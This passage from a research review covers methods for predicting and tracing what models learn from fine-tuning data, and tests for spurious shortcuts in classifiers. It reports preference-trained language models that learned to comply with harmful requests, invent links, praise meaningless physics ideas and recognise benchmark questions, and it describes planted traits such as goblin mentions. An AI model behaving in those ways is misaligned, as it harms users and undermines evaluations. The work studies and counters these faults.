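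The LMArena result is more worrying. In the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one response correctly refused a toxic request, the other often complied, and voters overwhelmingly chose the one that complied. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model, which predicts the response that raters would choose, on these votes. It was right 8.9% of the time on a safety test where guessing would give 25%. Reversing the votes on the 1,000 pairs where the feature was strongest raised this to 46.2% without significantly changing the model's other scores. They did not train a chatbot on the corrected votes, so it is unknown how the correction would affect one.

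The features also leave much of the raters' behaviour unexplained. They predicted the raters' choices with an average AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.77 for a black-box reward model. An autoencoder with 32 features is also unlikely to learn one for a pattern that occurs in only one pair in a thousand.

### Searching 260,000 pairs

Bhalla and colleagues, of the interpretability company Goodfire, looked for such rare patterns with a much larger autoencoder, then trained models to test their predictions. Their main dataset was Dolci, a set of about 260,000 preference pairs that the research institute Ai2 compiled for its Olmo 3 models. The reader model was Llama-3.1-8B after supervised fine-tuning, the same model they would then train on the pairs. They searched the data in two ways.

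The feature-conditioned search starts from properties of the responses and asks where in the dataset the labels favour them.

1. Group the features. An autoencoder with about 65,000 features splits broad behaviours into many narrow ones. The researchers linked features that tend to be active on the same texts and looked for tightly linked groups, which gave 814 groups.
2. Group the pairs by topic. For each pair, add up how often each feature group is active in the two responses together, then cluster pairs with similar totals. This produced 512 clusters with a median size of 401 pairs. The totals ignore which response won, so the clustering cannot create the difference that the later steps test for.
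3. Calculate a chosen-minus-rejected score. A feature counts as present in a response if it is active on more than 1% of the tokens. For each pair and each group R,

   u = (1/|R|) Σ (present in chosen − present in rejected)

   where the sum runs over the features in the group. If a group has ten features, of which four are present only in the chosen response and one only in the rejected response, the score is 0.3.
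4. Compare each cluster with the rest of the dataset, using Welch's two-sample test:

   z = (mean u inside − mean u outside) / √(s²ᵢₙ/nᵢₙ + s²ₒᵤₜ/nₒᵤₜ)

Here s² is the variance of the scores and n is the number of pairs. Suppose the average score is 0.12 in a cluster of 400 pairs and 0.02 elsewhere, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in both. Then z is about 6.7, far more than chance would normally produce. Comparing the cluster with the other pairs, not with zero, allows for tendencies across the whole dataset, such as chosen responses being longer.
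5. Check the result on two halves of the data. The researchers recalculated each difference on the even-numbered and odd-numbered rows, kept it only if it had the same sign in both, and ranked the remaining differences by the smaller of their two values.

The same-sign rule is a weak filter by itself, because pure noise would have the same sign in both halves about half the time, and 814 groups and 512 clusters give about 417,000 combinations to test. Ranking by the smaller difference keeps more flukes off the top of the list. Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge that z exaggerates the evidence when many pairs come from the same template or source.

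The prompt-conditioned search looks for habits that appear only with certain requests. It groups prompt features that occur in the same prompts, and separately groups response features whose chosen-minus-rejected differences rise and fall together. For each prompt group, it selects the pairs whose prompts express the group most strongly and compares their response scores with those of all other pairs, again using a two-sample test. Bhalla and colleagues describe no split-half check for this search.

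A result can mean different things depending on the request. If chosen responses contain more refusals overall, the model might learn to refuse dangerous requests or to refuse harmless requests for advice. The prompt-conditioned search can distinguish these two cases.

### How accurate the predictions were

Bhalla and colleagues trained the model on Dolci with DPO, then compared its responses to Dolci prompts before and after training to measure how much each feature group had changed. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in the actual changes (R² = 0.9) for the feature-conditioned search and 58% for the prompt-conditioned search. A group of prompts often made up only about 0.1% of the data, or some 260 pairs, which may be too few to change the model noticeably.

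An R² of 0.9 is impressive for a prediction made before training, but it was measured only on prompts from the dataset the model had trained on, and real users ask other things. The same autoencoder was also used for both the predictions and the measurements, so a behaviour for which it has no feature would be missing from both without lowering the R².

Unlike the projection difference, the score also leaves out the model's own response. Suppose the chosen response is slightly harmful, the rejected one is very harmful, and the model would have refused. The chosen-minus-rejected score would indicate a shift towards safety, but training could make the model less safe by making a slightly harmful answer more likely.

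Tests of specific behaviours are more convincing, because they do not depend on the autoencoder. The feature-conditioned search found pairs in which the chosen response complied with an unsafe request and the rejected response refused. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, the company's own account of the work, adds that many of these requests used a fictional setting as an excuse. On standard safety benchmarks, preference training did make four models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, more likely to comply with harmful requests. The largest had trained on Tulu 3's preference data instead of Dolci. The models also refused fewer harmless requests, so they had learned from the data to comply more in general.

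The prompt-conditioned search led to odder discoveries:

- When users asked for resources on sensitive subjects, the trained model gave many more links. The researchers checked them by hand and found that almost all were invented.
- When users proposed profound-sounding but meaningless ideas about physics, the trained model praised them, where the earlier model had replied neutrally. General tests of sycophancy showed almost no change, so a developer relying on those would have missed it.
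- The model became better at recognising which benchmark a question came from, which could make its test scores less trustworthy.
- The model became keener to write a peculiar kind of fan fiction in which characters break wind in a pond and the fish die. The chosen responses described the scene in detail and the rejected ones politely declined.

Nobody would have written a test for the last of these. Goodfire argues that asking a language model to read the dataset would work less well, because that model would have to guess what another model will learn, but the announcement gives no figures to support this. A language model might well notice the dying fish if someone showed it the right 260 pairs, so the main advantage of the search may be that it finds those pairs.

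### Goblins, and faults that stayed

Bhalla and colleagues tested their remedies on a defect they had planted. They rewrote the responses to 5% of the prompts in the supervised data to mention goblins. For 5% of the prompts in the preference data, they generated new pairs in which only the chosen response mentioned goblins. The resulting model mentioned goblins in about half of its responses to unrelated test questions. The researchers planted four other traits in the same way, including excessive cheerfulness and overconfidence.

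They then repeated the preference training with four remedies, each meant to remove the incentive to learn the trait:

- Reward shaping subtracts a penalty from the reward. The new reward is r − λs, where s measures how strongly the response shows the trait and λ sets the size of the penalty.
- Activation steering adds the trait's direction to the model's activations during training, so that the model has less need to change its own weights to produce the trait. Anthropic had used persona vectors in this way and compared it to a vaccine.
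- Inoculation prompting adds a request for the trait to the training prompts. The model can then attribute the trait to the request, which is absent when people use the model.
- Token filtering removes the words that express the trait.

All four greatly reduced the goblins. Token filtering worked less well on traits such as cheerfulness, which are spread over a whole response. But the researchers already knew the trait and used separate examples to build a direction for it, so the experiment in *Anatomy of Post-Training* tests removal rather than discovery. Goodfire says in its announcement that the search also identified the goblins, but does not give their rank.

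The faults in the real data were harder to remove. Reward shaping was the most consistent remedy for the weakened refusals, and it worked across models of different sizes. On average, even the best remedy only partly reduced the invented links, the flattery about physics, the fan fiction and the benchmark recognition. The reduction was statistically significant only for the links, and even those remained more frequent than before preference training.

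One reason is that each of these behaviours combines several concepts. To remove flattery about physics, the method has to separate it from politeness, agreement and everything else that occurs in the same responses. The mathematics behind the remedies assumes that concepts are independent, but in an experiment on formatting they were not. When the researchers penalised only one kind of formatting, such as bold text, the model usually used less of other kinds too, such as tables and emojis.

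The fan fiction had a second cause. Removing the matching preference pairs did not stop training from encouraging it. The researchers then found a substantially larger cluster of such stories in the supervised fine-tuning data. Someone who searched only the preference pairs would have found the problem but underestimated how much fan fiction the model was trained on.

### Working back from a behaviour

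Developers who have trained a model and noticed a fault can start from that fault. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* did this for OLMo 2 7B, an earlier Ai2 model. After preference training, the model complied with some harmful requests it had previously refused, but only when the request came with an instruction about the form of the answer, such as a word limit.

The method compares two kinds of difference. The researchers collected 150 prompts that the model refused before preference training and complied with afterwards. For each one, they subtracted the activations on the refusal from the activations on the harmful answer, and averaged the results into a single vector b. For each training pair, they subtracted the activations on the rejected response from those on the chosen one, giving a vector d. They then ranked all 378,000 pairs by cosine similarity:

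cos(b, d) = b · d / (‖b‖ ‖d‖)

A value near 1 means the pair pushes the model in the direction its behaviour changed. In the highest-ranked pairs, the chosen response complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected response refused. The researchers changed the data in three ways, retrained the model each time and tested it on 120 new prompts.

| Change to the data | Reduction in harmful responses |
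|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the chosen and rejected labels on those pairs | 78% |
| Remove all data from the four worst of the 20 models that wrote the responses | 84% |

The retraining results are strong evidence that the pairs contributed to the behaviour, which a ranking alone could not establish. Swapping the labels worked, which suggests that many of the pairs were mislabelled. Swapping slightly lowered the model's maths score, while removing the pairs did not.

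Removing the 30,000 pairs, which made up 8% of the dataset, left 37% of the harmful behaviour. In the lowest-ranked pairs, the chosen response refused the request, sometimes one as mild as writing a sarcastic review of a children's programme. The dataset trained the model both to comply and to refuse, and a small sample could have given either impression, which helps to explain why the cause was hard to see by reading.

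Ranking the full dataset with the vector cost about $30 once the researchers had built it, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for a language model that rated how toxic each response was. The vector method also reduced the behaviour most, although the other two did better when the researchers removed only a few pairs.

Concept Influence, the method that Kowal and colleagues propose, needs a named trait and a test question on which the model shows it. Because standard influence functions target the loss on one particular answer, they often pick out examples that merely share words with it. Kowal and colleagues replace that loss with the strength of a concept in the model's activations, v · a(x_test), where v can be a persona vector or a feature from a sparse autoencoder. Giving a training example z slightly more weight then changes the concept's strength in proportion to

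−∇[v · a(x_test)]ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

In one test, a model had answered a question about revenge with violent advice that also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. Standard influence functions ranked training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food highest, while Concept Influence ranked examples about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime highest.

Kowal and colleagues get from the formula to the projection difference by dropping the Hessian H, and then a matrix that describes how far a change learned from one text carries over to another. Without that matrix, the calculation no longer includes the test question. It only estimates how strongly training on z pushes the activations along v, using the gap between the training response and the model's own response. This may be why the projection difference struggled with the maths mistakes, where the harm had to carry over from sums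 to questions about morals.

| Method | Time for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 seconds |
| Projection difference | 142 seconds |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds |
| Standard influence functions | 1,161 seconds |

The two slower figures do not include computing the inverse Hessian, so the real gap is larger. But Concept Influence did best on all four datasets with planted harm. On the insecure code dataset, a model trained on all the data scored about 1 out of 100 for "evil", while one trained on the highest-ranked examples scored about 10. An average over the whole dataset could easily have hidden these examples.

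The vector filter, which takes the least compute of these methods, worked best on real data. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a model on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which 2% to 3% were toxic. Training on all the conversations raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on the 5% that the filter ranked as safest gave the same instruction-following score and an "evil" score of 0.8. That is a large saving in data, but all of these "evil" scores are very low on a scale of 100, so the experiment provides little evidence about datasets that do serious damage.

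### Evidence from other teams

Goodfire has a commercial interest in these results. It is building the methods from *Anatomy of Post-Training* into Silico, a product for people who train models, and it invites readers of its announcement to sign up. The attribution studies on preference data and Concept Influence are not fully separate from this work, since Matthew Kowal and Santiago Aranguri each co-wrote one of them and also co-wrote *Anatomy of Post-Training*.

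Ai2 (2026) describes the findings about Dolci approvingly, which is some evidence for them because they reflect badly on its own dataset. But its account summarizes Goodfire's experiments and does not repeat them. Ai2 explains that others could repeat them because it has published the individual preference pairs, the training recipes and copies of the model from each stage. Anyone attempting an exact replication would first have to establish which layer the autoencoder took its input from and which texts it was trained on, because the main text and the appendix of *Anatomy of Post-Training* differ on both.

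The closest thing to independent confirmation is *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, in which Sun, Conmy and Engels measured the values Olmo-3-7B-Instruct expressed at each stage of its training. Safety-related values became stronger during supervised fine-tuning and weaker during DPO, which agrees with Goodfire's finding about refusals. They also predicted the changes during DPO from the dataset alone, by comparing the difference between activations on chosen and rejected responses with a direction for each value. The predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation of 0.74.

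This supports the general idea that chosen-minus-rejected activations can forecast what DPO will do, but it is weaker evidence that they can forecast many separate behaviours. Values such as caution and legality tend to lead to refusals, so a single shift towards compliance could change many of them at once and produce much of the correlation. The study did not use Goodfire's feature groups, so it does not test the R² of 0.9.

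The weakened refusals are the best-supported finding. Goodfire found them in Dolci, Sun and colleagues saw a matching change in Olmo's values, and Movva and colleagues, using a different method and different data, found the same preference among LMArena's voters. No other team has reported checking the invented links or the flattery about physics.

What a model learns can depend on the training algorithm as well as the data. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that different preference-optimisation algorithms can give a model different values, even when the training pairs are the same. Bhalla and colleagues tested their predictions only with DPO, so a developer using another algorithm would have to check them again.

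## Confirming that a model uses a suspected shortcut

If a heatmap highlights the hospital tag, the model's output should change when someone adds the tag, removes it or retrains the model without it. Developers can run all three tests before they deploy the model. Researchers checked the forecasts about fine-tuning in a similar way, by training models and measuring how their behaviour changed.

### Adding the feature

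The most direct test is to add the suspected feature to inputs that lack it and measure the share of the model's answers that switch to the class linked to that feature. Adebayo and colleagues use this measure, called the spurious score.

Suppose two developers train models on the same hand radiographs, and most of the young children's radiographs have a tag. Each developer takes 100 untagged radiographs that their model classifies as "older" and pastes the tag onto them. The first model changes its answer to "young child" for 88 of them, a score of 0.88, and the second does so for 6, a score of 0.06. By Adebayo and colleagues' cut-offs of 0.85 and 0.1, the first model relies on the tag and the second passes the test for this tag and class. Searching the data could not have distinguished the models, because both were trained on the same images.

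With only 100 images, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 80% to 93% for the first model and from 3% to 12% for the second, so either model's true value could be on the other side of its cut-off. The cut-offs were used to pick out clear cases for an experiment, so they are not a safety standard. A model that scored 0.4 would still misclassify many tagged patients.

The score counts only changed answers, so it can be low even when the tag has a real effect. If the tag raised the probability of "young child" by 0.2 in every image, the answer would change only where the probability without the tag was between 0.3 and 0.5. Recording the change in probability as well would reveal the effect.

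Some answers change after any edit. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) tests how language models decide written cases by changing an irrelevant detail, such as a person's name, and counting how many decisions flip. About 5% of the 300 control pairs, which differed only in punctuation or a synonym, also flipped. For the radiographs, a suitable control is a blank patch of the same size and in the same place as the tag. If the blank patch switched 5 of the 100 answers, the second model's 6 switches would be no evidence that it used the tag.

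The blank patch also controls for unnatural edits. A pasted tag may cover part of a bone or have a sharper edge than a real one, and the model may react to that instead of the tag. The model may also ignore a copy that looks too unlike a real tag, which could hide its use of the shortcut. To check for this, one can erase the real tag from an image and then paste the copy in its place. If the model relies on the tag, erasing it should change the answer, and pasting the copy should change it back.

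Many features cannot be pasted into an image to test whether a model uses them. Delzer and Bender studied a classifier for blond hair that could use the person's sex as a shortcut. Beard, hairstyle, chin, eyebrows and make-up can all indicate sex in a photograph, but none is conclusive alone. A hospital's characteristics are equally hard to add to an X-ray. Pasting in the hospital's marker tests only whether the model uses the marker, and would miss a model that recognises the hospital by image sharpness.

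### Removing the feature

Adding a feature tests whether it is enough to change the model's answer, while removing it tests whether it is necessary for that answer. The two tests can give different results. For example, the made-up model from the discussion of heatmaps adds 2 points for a tag and up to 1 for immature bones, then caps the total at 1. Pasting a tag onto an image of an adult's hand raises the model's output from 0 to 1. Removing the tag from an image of a child with fully immature bones leaves the output at 1, because the bones alone reach the cap.

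Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee (2022), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations and Correcting them with an Explanation-based Learning*, searched for a shortcut without knowing its location by removing parts of images. They used small pictures of clothes, with an added square that was always in the same place for a given class. They divided a picture of a sneaker into 49 patches and replaced each one with the patch in the same position from 50 pictures of shirts. After each replacement, they ran the model 100 times with random units switched off and averaged its confidence that the picture showed a sneaker. For the four sneakers they plotted, confidence fell far more when they replaced the patch containing the added square than when they replaced any other.

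This search would miss a blurred image or a mark that moves around. Some swaps also had little effect because the shirt had bright pixels in that patch, so the result depends on the replacement.

### Counterfactual editing

A counterfactual generator automatically searches for a small edit that flips the model's answer. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* calls the counterfactual true if the edit changes a feature that defines the class, and false if it changes a confounding feature. Delzer and Bender give the example of a smile detector trained on photographs whose watermark was usually bolder on smiling faces. A true counterfactual turns up the corners of the mouth, while a false one makes the watermark bolder and leaves the mouth alone, which shows that the watermark can change the answer.

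The search for a counterfactual needs constraints, because invisible noise can also change a network's prediction without explaining it. The generator that Delzer and Bender used has an image-generating model to keep the picture realistic. It follows the gradients of a smoother copy of the classifier, which makes it less likely to stop at a meaningless change. It also tries to change one feature at a time, and avoids features it has already changed when generating further counterfactuals.

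Someone with expertise has to sort the true counterfactuals from the false ones. In microscope images of breast-cancer tissue, some edits seemed to change the cells and others mostly the colour, and Delzer and Bender could not tell whether the edits were good. A generator trained on the biased data may also have learned to change two features together, in which case it would be unclear which one flipped the model's answer.

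### Retraining without the suspect data

If a shortcut comes from particular training examples, a model trained without them should not have it. Adebayo and colleagues made their normal and spurious models similarly, by training on clean and contaminated versions of the same images. They trained five models of each kind from different random starting points, which matters because two training runs on the same data can differ by chance. For language models, the retraining after Goodfire removed suspect preference pairs is the same kind of test.

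Deleting examples can remove more than the shortcut. In the dataset of 1,000 hands, deleting all 220 tagged images would leave 780 images, only 20 of them from young children. The new model might miss young children because it had seen so few, rather than because the old model had used the tag. Covering the corner of every image would remove the tag and keep the images of children. If the suspect examples must be deleted, a fair comparison is a second model trained after deleting the same number of examples from each class at random.

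Retraining shows what a model can learn from the data, which may differ from what the existing model does. The second model above scored 0.06, but its developer could retrain on the same tagged images and get a model that scores 0.88. A confounder can also remain after the deletion if the new model recognises the hospital from another clue.

### Testing on data from another source

Test images from the same source as the training data usually contain the same shortcut. Delzer and Bender's network for breast-cancer tissue correctly classified 99.0% of its validation images, in which the hospital matched the diagnosis 98% of the time, as in training. On a test set with equal numbers of each combination of hospital and diagnosis, accuracy was 55.3% overall and 9.2% for the worst combination.

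Images from other sources can contain the same shortcut, such as chest tubes in X-rays of collapsed lungs. A good result on outside data is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't rely on the shortcut, unless someone checks how the suspected feature correlates with the label in those data.

A bad result on another hospital's data is also ambiguous, because that hospital may have sicker patients, worse images or stricter labels. Researchers who tested COVID-19 detectors on outside X-rays therefore looked for other explanations as well. An outside test can show that there is a problem, but an insertion or removal test is better at identifying what the problem is.

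### From 625 candidates to nine

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates both proposing shortcuts that a text classifier might use and testing whether it uses them. It mainly studies MultiNLI, a dataset in which a model decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

1. Show GPT-4o batches of training examples without their labels and ask for surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns yes or no for any text. This produced 625 candidates.
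2. Have a second language model check the code, and remove faulty patterns and duplicates. This left 172.
3. Test each pattern for a correlation with a label, and test the survivors again on held-out examples. Rank those that pass by the strength of the correlation, how often they occur and how well they predict the label, and keep the top ten.
4. Check whether the classifier gives the linked label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong. All ten passed.
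5. Ask GPT-4o to remove the pattern from a text with as few changes as possible. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and the second model checks that the correct label is the same.
6. Count the classifier as using the pattern if removal lowers the probability of the linked label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

The classifier based on BERT used nine of the ten patterns, and one based on RoBERTa, a later model of the same size class, used six. The table lists five of these patterns. The odds ratio is the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent.

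| Pattern | Linked label | Odds ratio | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Follows | 3.5 | Uses it | Uses it |
| Negative word in the second sentence | Contradicts | 2.9 | Uses it | Uses it |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neither | 3.3 | Uses it | Uses it |
| Absolute words with opposite meanings, such as "all" and "none" | Contradicts | 8.1 | Uses it | Not confirmed |
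| "Always" or "every" in the first sentence, "never" or "no" in the second | Contradicts | 10.0 | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

The tests did not show that either classifier used the pattern with the strongest correlation in the data. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as a sign that correlation does not guarantee reliance. They are right in general, but this pattern is poor evidence for it. Removing the pattern lowered the probability by 7.4 points on average, almost as much as the 7.9 points for negative words. But the pattern was rare, with only 27 edited examples compared with 421 for negative words, and the researchers calculated that their test had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size they saw.

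Nine out of ten also can't be taken as the rate for all the original candidates, because the list stopped at ten and nobody knows how many lower-ranked patterns the classifiers use.

The edits are the weakest part of the method. A person checked 50 of the edited sentence pairs and judged that the label had shifted in five, for example when "never" became "rarely". If the right answer changes in a tenth of the pairs, even a model with no shortcuts could lower its probability for the original label by up to 10 points on average, and BERT's drops for the nine confirmed patterns were about 7 to 15 points. But RoBERTa's probabilities barely changed on the same edits for three of the patterns, so those edits probably did not change the right answer much.

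On a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, both classifiers used all ten patterns tested. When a text contained several patterns, the edits here and in MultiNLI removed them together, so each drop is an upper limit on the effect of any single pattern. When the researchers removed one pattern and kept the others, nine of the ten still passed the test for BERT. Removing religious words lowered the probability of "toxic" by 43 points, which is concerning because a comment about religion is not necessarily toxic. The largest drop, 67 points, came from removing insults such as "idiot", which are arguably what a toxicity classifier should look for, so the test can show that a classifier uses a pattern but not that the pattern is spurious.

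In film reviews, by contrast, BERT used none of the patterns common enough to test, such as "excellent" or "terrible". There were five such patterns in one dataset and eight in another. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because such words express the opinion that the classifier is supposed to detect. That explanation fits badly with the result for insults, which are just as central to toxicity. A more likely reason is that the edits had to preserve the opinion, so the reviews still contained many other words that expressed it.

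One run of the whole procedure on MultiNLI cost less than $10 in language-model fees. The procedure can only find features that a line of code can express, so it misses features such as topic or writing style.

### What a repair says about the diagnosis

If a model uses a shortcut, removing it should improve the model's accuracy on examples where the shortcut misleads. Ravuru and Srivastava retrained BERT to depend less on the patterns they had confirmed, then tested it on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to mislead models that rely on the words the two sentences share. With the best method, accuracy rose from 52.4% to 65.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. This supports the diagnosis, but the remaining errors could come from the same shortcut, another shortcut or a poor grasp of the sentences.

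Delzer and Bender's reproducibility study, published in April 2026, tested five repairs on shortcuts that the researchers already knew:

- **DFR** retrains only the last layer, on equal numbers of images from each combination of class and misleading feature.
- **Group DRO** continues training the whole network and gives more weight to the combinations with the highest loss.
- **P-ClArC** finds the direction of the misleading feature in the activations, as a concept activation vector does, and removes it.
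- **RR-ClArC** continues training with a penalty on how strongly the output responds to that direction.
- **CFKD** generates counterfactuals, has a teacher pick out the false ones and adds them to the training data with their original label.

The last three use explanation tools. All except CFKD require knowing which images have the misleading feature. The study used five image datasets, four of them in two versions that differed in how the feature was distributed between the classes. Except for the follicles, each version had 800 training images, with only eight in each rare combination. The table gives the test accuracy in percent, averaged over the four combinations, for six of the nine versions.

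| Task and misleading feature | Before | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright or dark square; background brightness | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Smile; watermark | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair; sex | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Cancer in tissue; hospital, version 1 | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
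| Cancer in tissue; hospital, version 2 | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 |
| Stage of ovarian follicle; size | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

CFKD did best overall, but the comparison favoured it. Bender helped develop both CFKD and the counterfactual generator, and the teacher was a network trained on balanced data, which the other methods did not have.

A failed repair is weak evidence against a diagnosis. In the second version of the tissue data, three repairs helped and two did not, although all five targeted the same shortcut. DFR often failed because it had only 32 images to retrain on in most datasets, and the network usually classified all of them correctly already, which left almost no error to learn from.

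A successful repair is better evidence, but it can also mislead, because a repair can work better with inaccurate labels than with correct ones. Delzer and Bender repeated the experiments, taking the labels for the misleading feature from SpRAy's heatmap clusters. In the smile data, many of these labels were wrong for the rare combinations, yet Group DRO reached 59.6% with them and 56.3% with the correct labels. On the follicles, P-ClArC also did better with SpRAy's labels.

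The researchers attribute much of this to how they had to choose between versions of a repaired model. Most validation sets had two images of each rare combination, so a single image could change the average accuracy by 12.5 percentage points. A model that classifies half of such images correctly has a one in four chance of getting both right, which would make it look fully repaired. With SpRAy's labels on the follicles, choosing the RR-ClArC model with the best validation accuracy was little better than picking one at random.

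Extra training can also improve a model for reasons unrelated to the shortcut. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) controls for this in CFKD with a "random teacher", which keeps or discards each counterfactual by chance. If the model improves as much with the random teacher as with a real one, the improvement came from having more images and is not evidence that the model used the shortcut.

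Repeating the removal test after a repair gives more specific evidence than accuracy alone. Hagos and colleagues retrained their clothes classifier with a penalty for focusing on the added squares, then swapped the patches again. The average change in certainty fell from 0.50 to 0.15. Some of the remaining 0.15 may come from swapping any patch at all, and testing the repaired model with patches swapped elsewhere in the images would show how much.

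## Whether explanations reveal shortcuts nobody suspects

A developer can paste a tag onto an image, or retrain a model without it, only after someone has thought of the tag. Developers hope that explanations will give them the idea. Anyone who looks through some heatmaps, sees nothing odd and releases the model is making four assumptions:

1. The inspected inputs contain the shortcut.
2. The explanation shows the shortcut if the model relies on it.
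3. The explanation of a sound model looks different.
4. The person looking at the explanation notices the shortcut and acts on it.

An explanation check catches a model's shortcut only if the inspected inputs contain it, the explanation shows it and the reviewer notices it. If each step worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, the check would catch only about half of all shortcuts. A warning is also weak evidence of a defect if sound models produce the same heatmaps as defective ones.

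### Tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo and colleagues tested all four assumptions in their 2022 study, which is also the source of the hand radiograph example. Their datasets were knee radiographs, photographs of ten dog breeds, and hand radiographs to be sorted into five age groups. They marked the images of one class with a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background. Models trained on the marked images were called "spurious" and models trained on clean images "normal". The spurious score confirmed that only the spurious models relied on the mark.

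They then compared heatmaps using structural similarity, a measure that is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They made three kinds of comparison:

- Known-signal detection compares a spurious model's heatmap for a tagged image with an ideal heatmap that highlights only the tag. A high value is good.
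- Cause for concern compares a spurious and a normal model's heatmaps for the same untagged image. A high value is bad, because a developer looking at untagged images would see nothing unusual.
- False alarm compares the two models' heatmaps for the same tagged image. A high value is bad, because the normal model then appears to use the tag as well. A variant compares the normal model's heatmap with the ideal one.

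The table gives the results for tagged hands. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, and guided backpropagation discards negative values as it works backwards through the network.

| Measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
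| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm, against the ideal heatmap | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

A developer who already suspects the tag can therefore get some confirmation from a heatmap, but only if the heatmap is for a tagged image and for the class linked to the tag.

### Images without the tag

A small random sample of images can easily miss a rare tag, so someone who does not suspect the tag may never look at an image that contains it.

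Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the cause-for-concern values that heatmaps do not reveal an unknown tag, but on their own scale the values do not support this for most of the methods. Across the three datasets, the values for the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients were between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak similarity or just above it, so the two models' heatmaps looked different even without a tag in the image. Only guided backpropagation, at 0.64 to 0.75, produced similar heatmaps for the two models.

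But a difference between heatmaps may not reveal a shortcut. A developer usually has only one model, with no version trained on clean data to compare it with. Two normal models trained from different random starting points might also produce heatmaps that are only weakly similar, in which case the similarity of 0.37 would have nothing to do with the tag. None of the study's measures compares two normal models, so its results can't rule this out.

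The scale may not carry over to other studies. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) calculated the same measures for heatmaps of pure noise and got a cause-for-concern value of 0.996. Adebayo and colleagues had estimated the similarity of two random images at less than 0.00023. The two teams may have scaled their heatmaps differently, but "weak" and "high" mean little without a baseline from random noise.

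Concept-based explanations depend even more on knowing what to look for. For the hand radiographs, Adebayo and colleagues used TCAV to test the parts that a radiologist would inspect, such as the finger joints and the wrist. The normal and spurious models' scores for these concepts did not differ significantly. With so few concepts, the test could have missed a real difference, but the scores would have given a developer no reason to suspect a tag.

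A method called ACE chooses concepts automatically by cutting images into segments. In the researchers' test, its segmentation step isolated the tag in only 25% of the images and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

Training-data attribution was misleadingly reassuring. One common check is the share of top-ranked training examples in the same class as the test image. This share rose when the model relied on the shortcut, probably because the top-ranked examples for a tagged hand were other tagged hands, all from one age group. A developer who used this share to measure quality would have preferred the defective model.

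### Shortcuts that do not show up

The heatmaps failed to reveal blur even when the researchers knew to look for it. The known-signal values were 0.13 to 0.21 for hands and at most 0.35 in any dataset.

In 2020, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues reported a more encouraging result in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*. They tested 15 attribution methods on four kinds of defect.

| Defect | What the researchers did | What the heatmaps showed |
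|---|---|---|
| Background gives away the class | Put every bird on a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest | They highlighted the background |
| Wrong labels | Flipped 10% of the training labels | An image's heatmap looked similar whether its label was right or wrong (0.73 to 0.99) |
| Damaged model | Replaced the network's weights with random ones, layer by layer | Guided backpropagation and several related methods hardly responded to changes in the later layers |
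| Unfamiliar inputs | Gave pictures of clothes to models trained on other things | Some heatmaps looked like those of a model trained on clothes |

The background result is weaker than it looks. Thirteen of the 15 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against an ideal heatmap that highlighted only the background, and the other two scored below 0.1. All 15 scored at least 0.78 against a second standard, which was each method's own heatmap of the background without the animal. A method could therefore score well on the second standard by producing similar heatmaps with and without the animal. One method scored 0.075 against the ideal heatmap and 0.98 against its own.

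Zhou and colleagues also object that if a model uses both the animal and the background, nobody knows how much of a correct heatmap should fall on the background. The network was 97% accurate on backgrounds without animals, which shows that it could use the background. But a model that Zhou and colleagues trained on the same dataset was also highly accurate on the animals alone.

Their own experiment with bird photographs avoided this problem by scrambling the labels. No method gave the planted artifacts full credit. The researchers also made some artifacts fainter, for instance by printing a watermark in smaller type. SHAP gave fainter watermarks less credit, even though the model relied on them just as much. The other methods showed no consistent trend, so none was especially good at exposing the artifacts that people are most likely to miss.

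In another test, Zhou and colleagues let the birds themselves predict the label to some extent. Let r be the share of labels left unchanged, so that a model could reach an accuracy of at most r from the birds alone. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model that uses the artifact reaches 1. Shapley values, a standard way of dividing credit, average what the artifact adds when it comes first and when it comes second:

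½[(1 − 0.5) + (1 − r)] = ½(1.5 − r)

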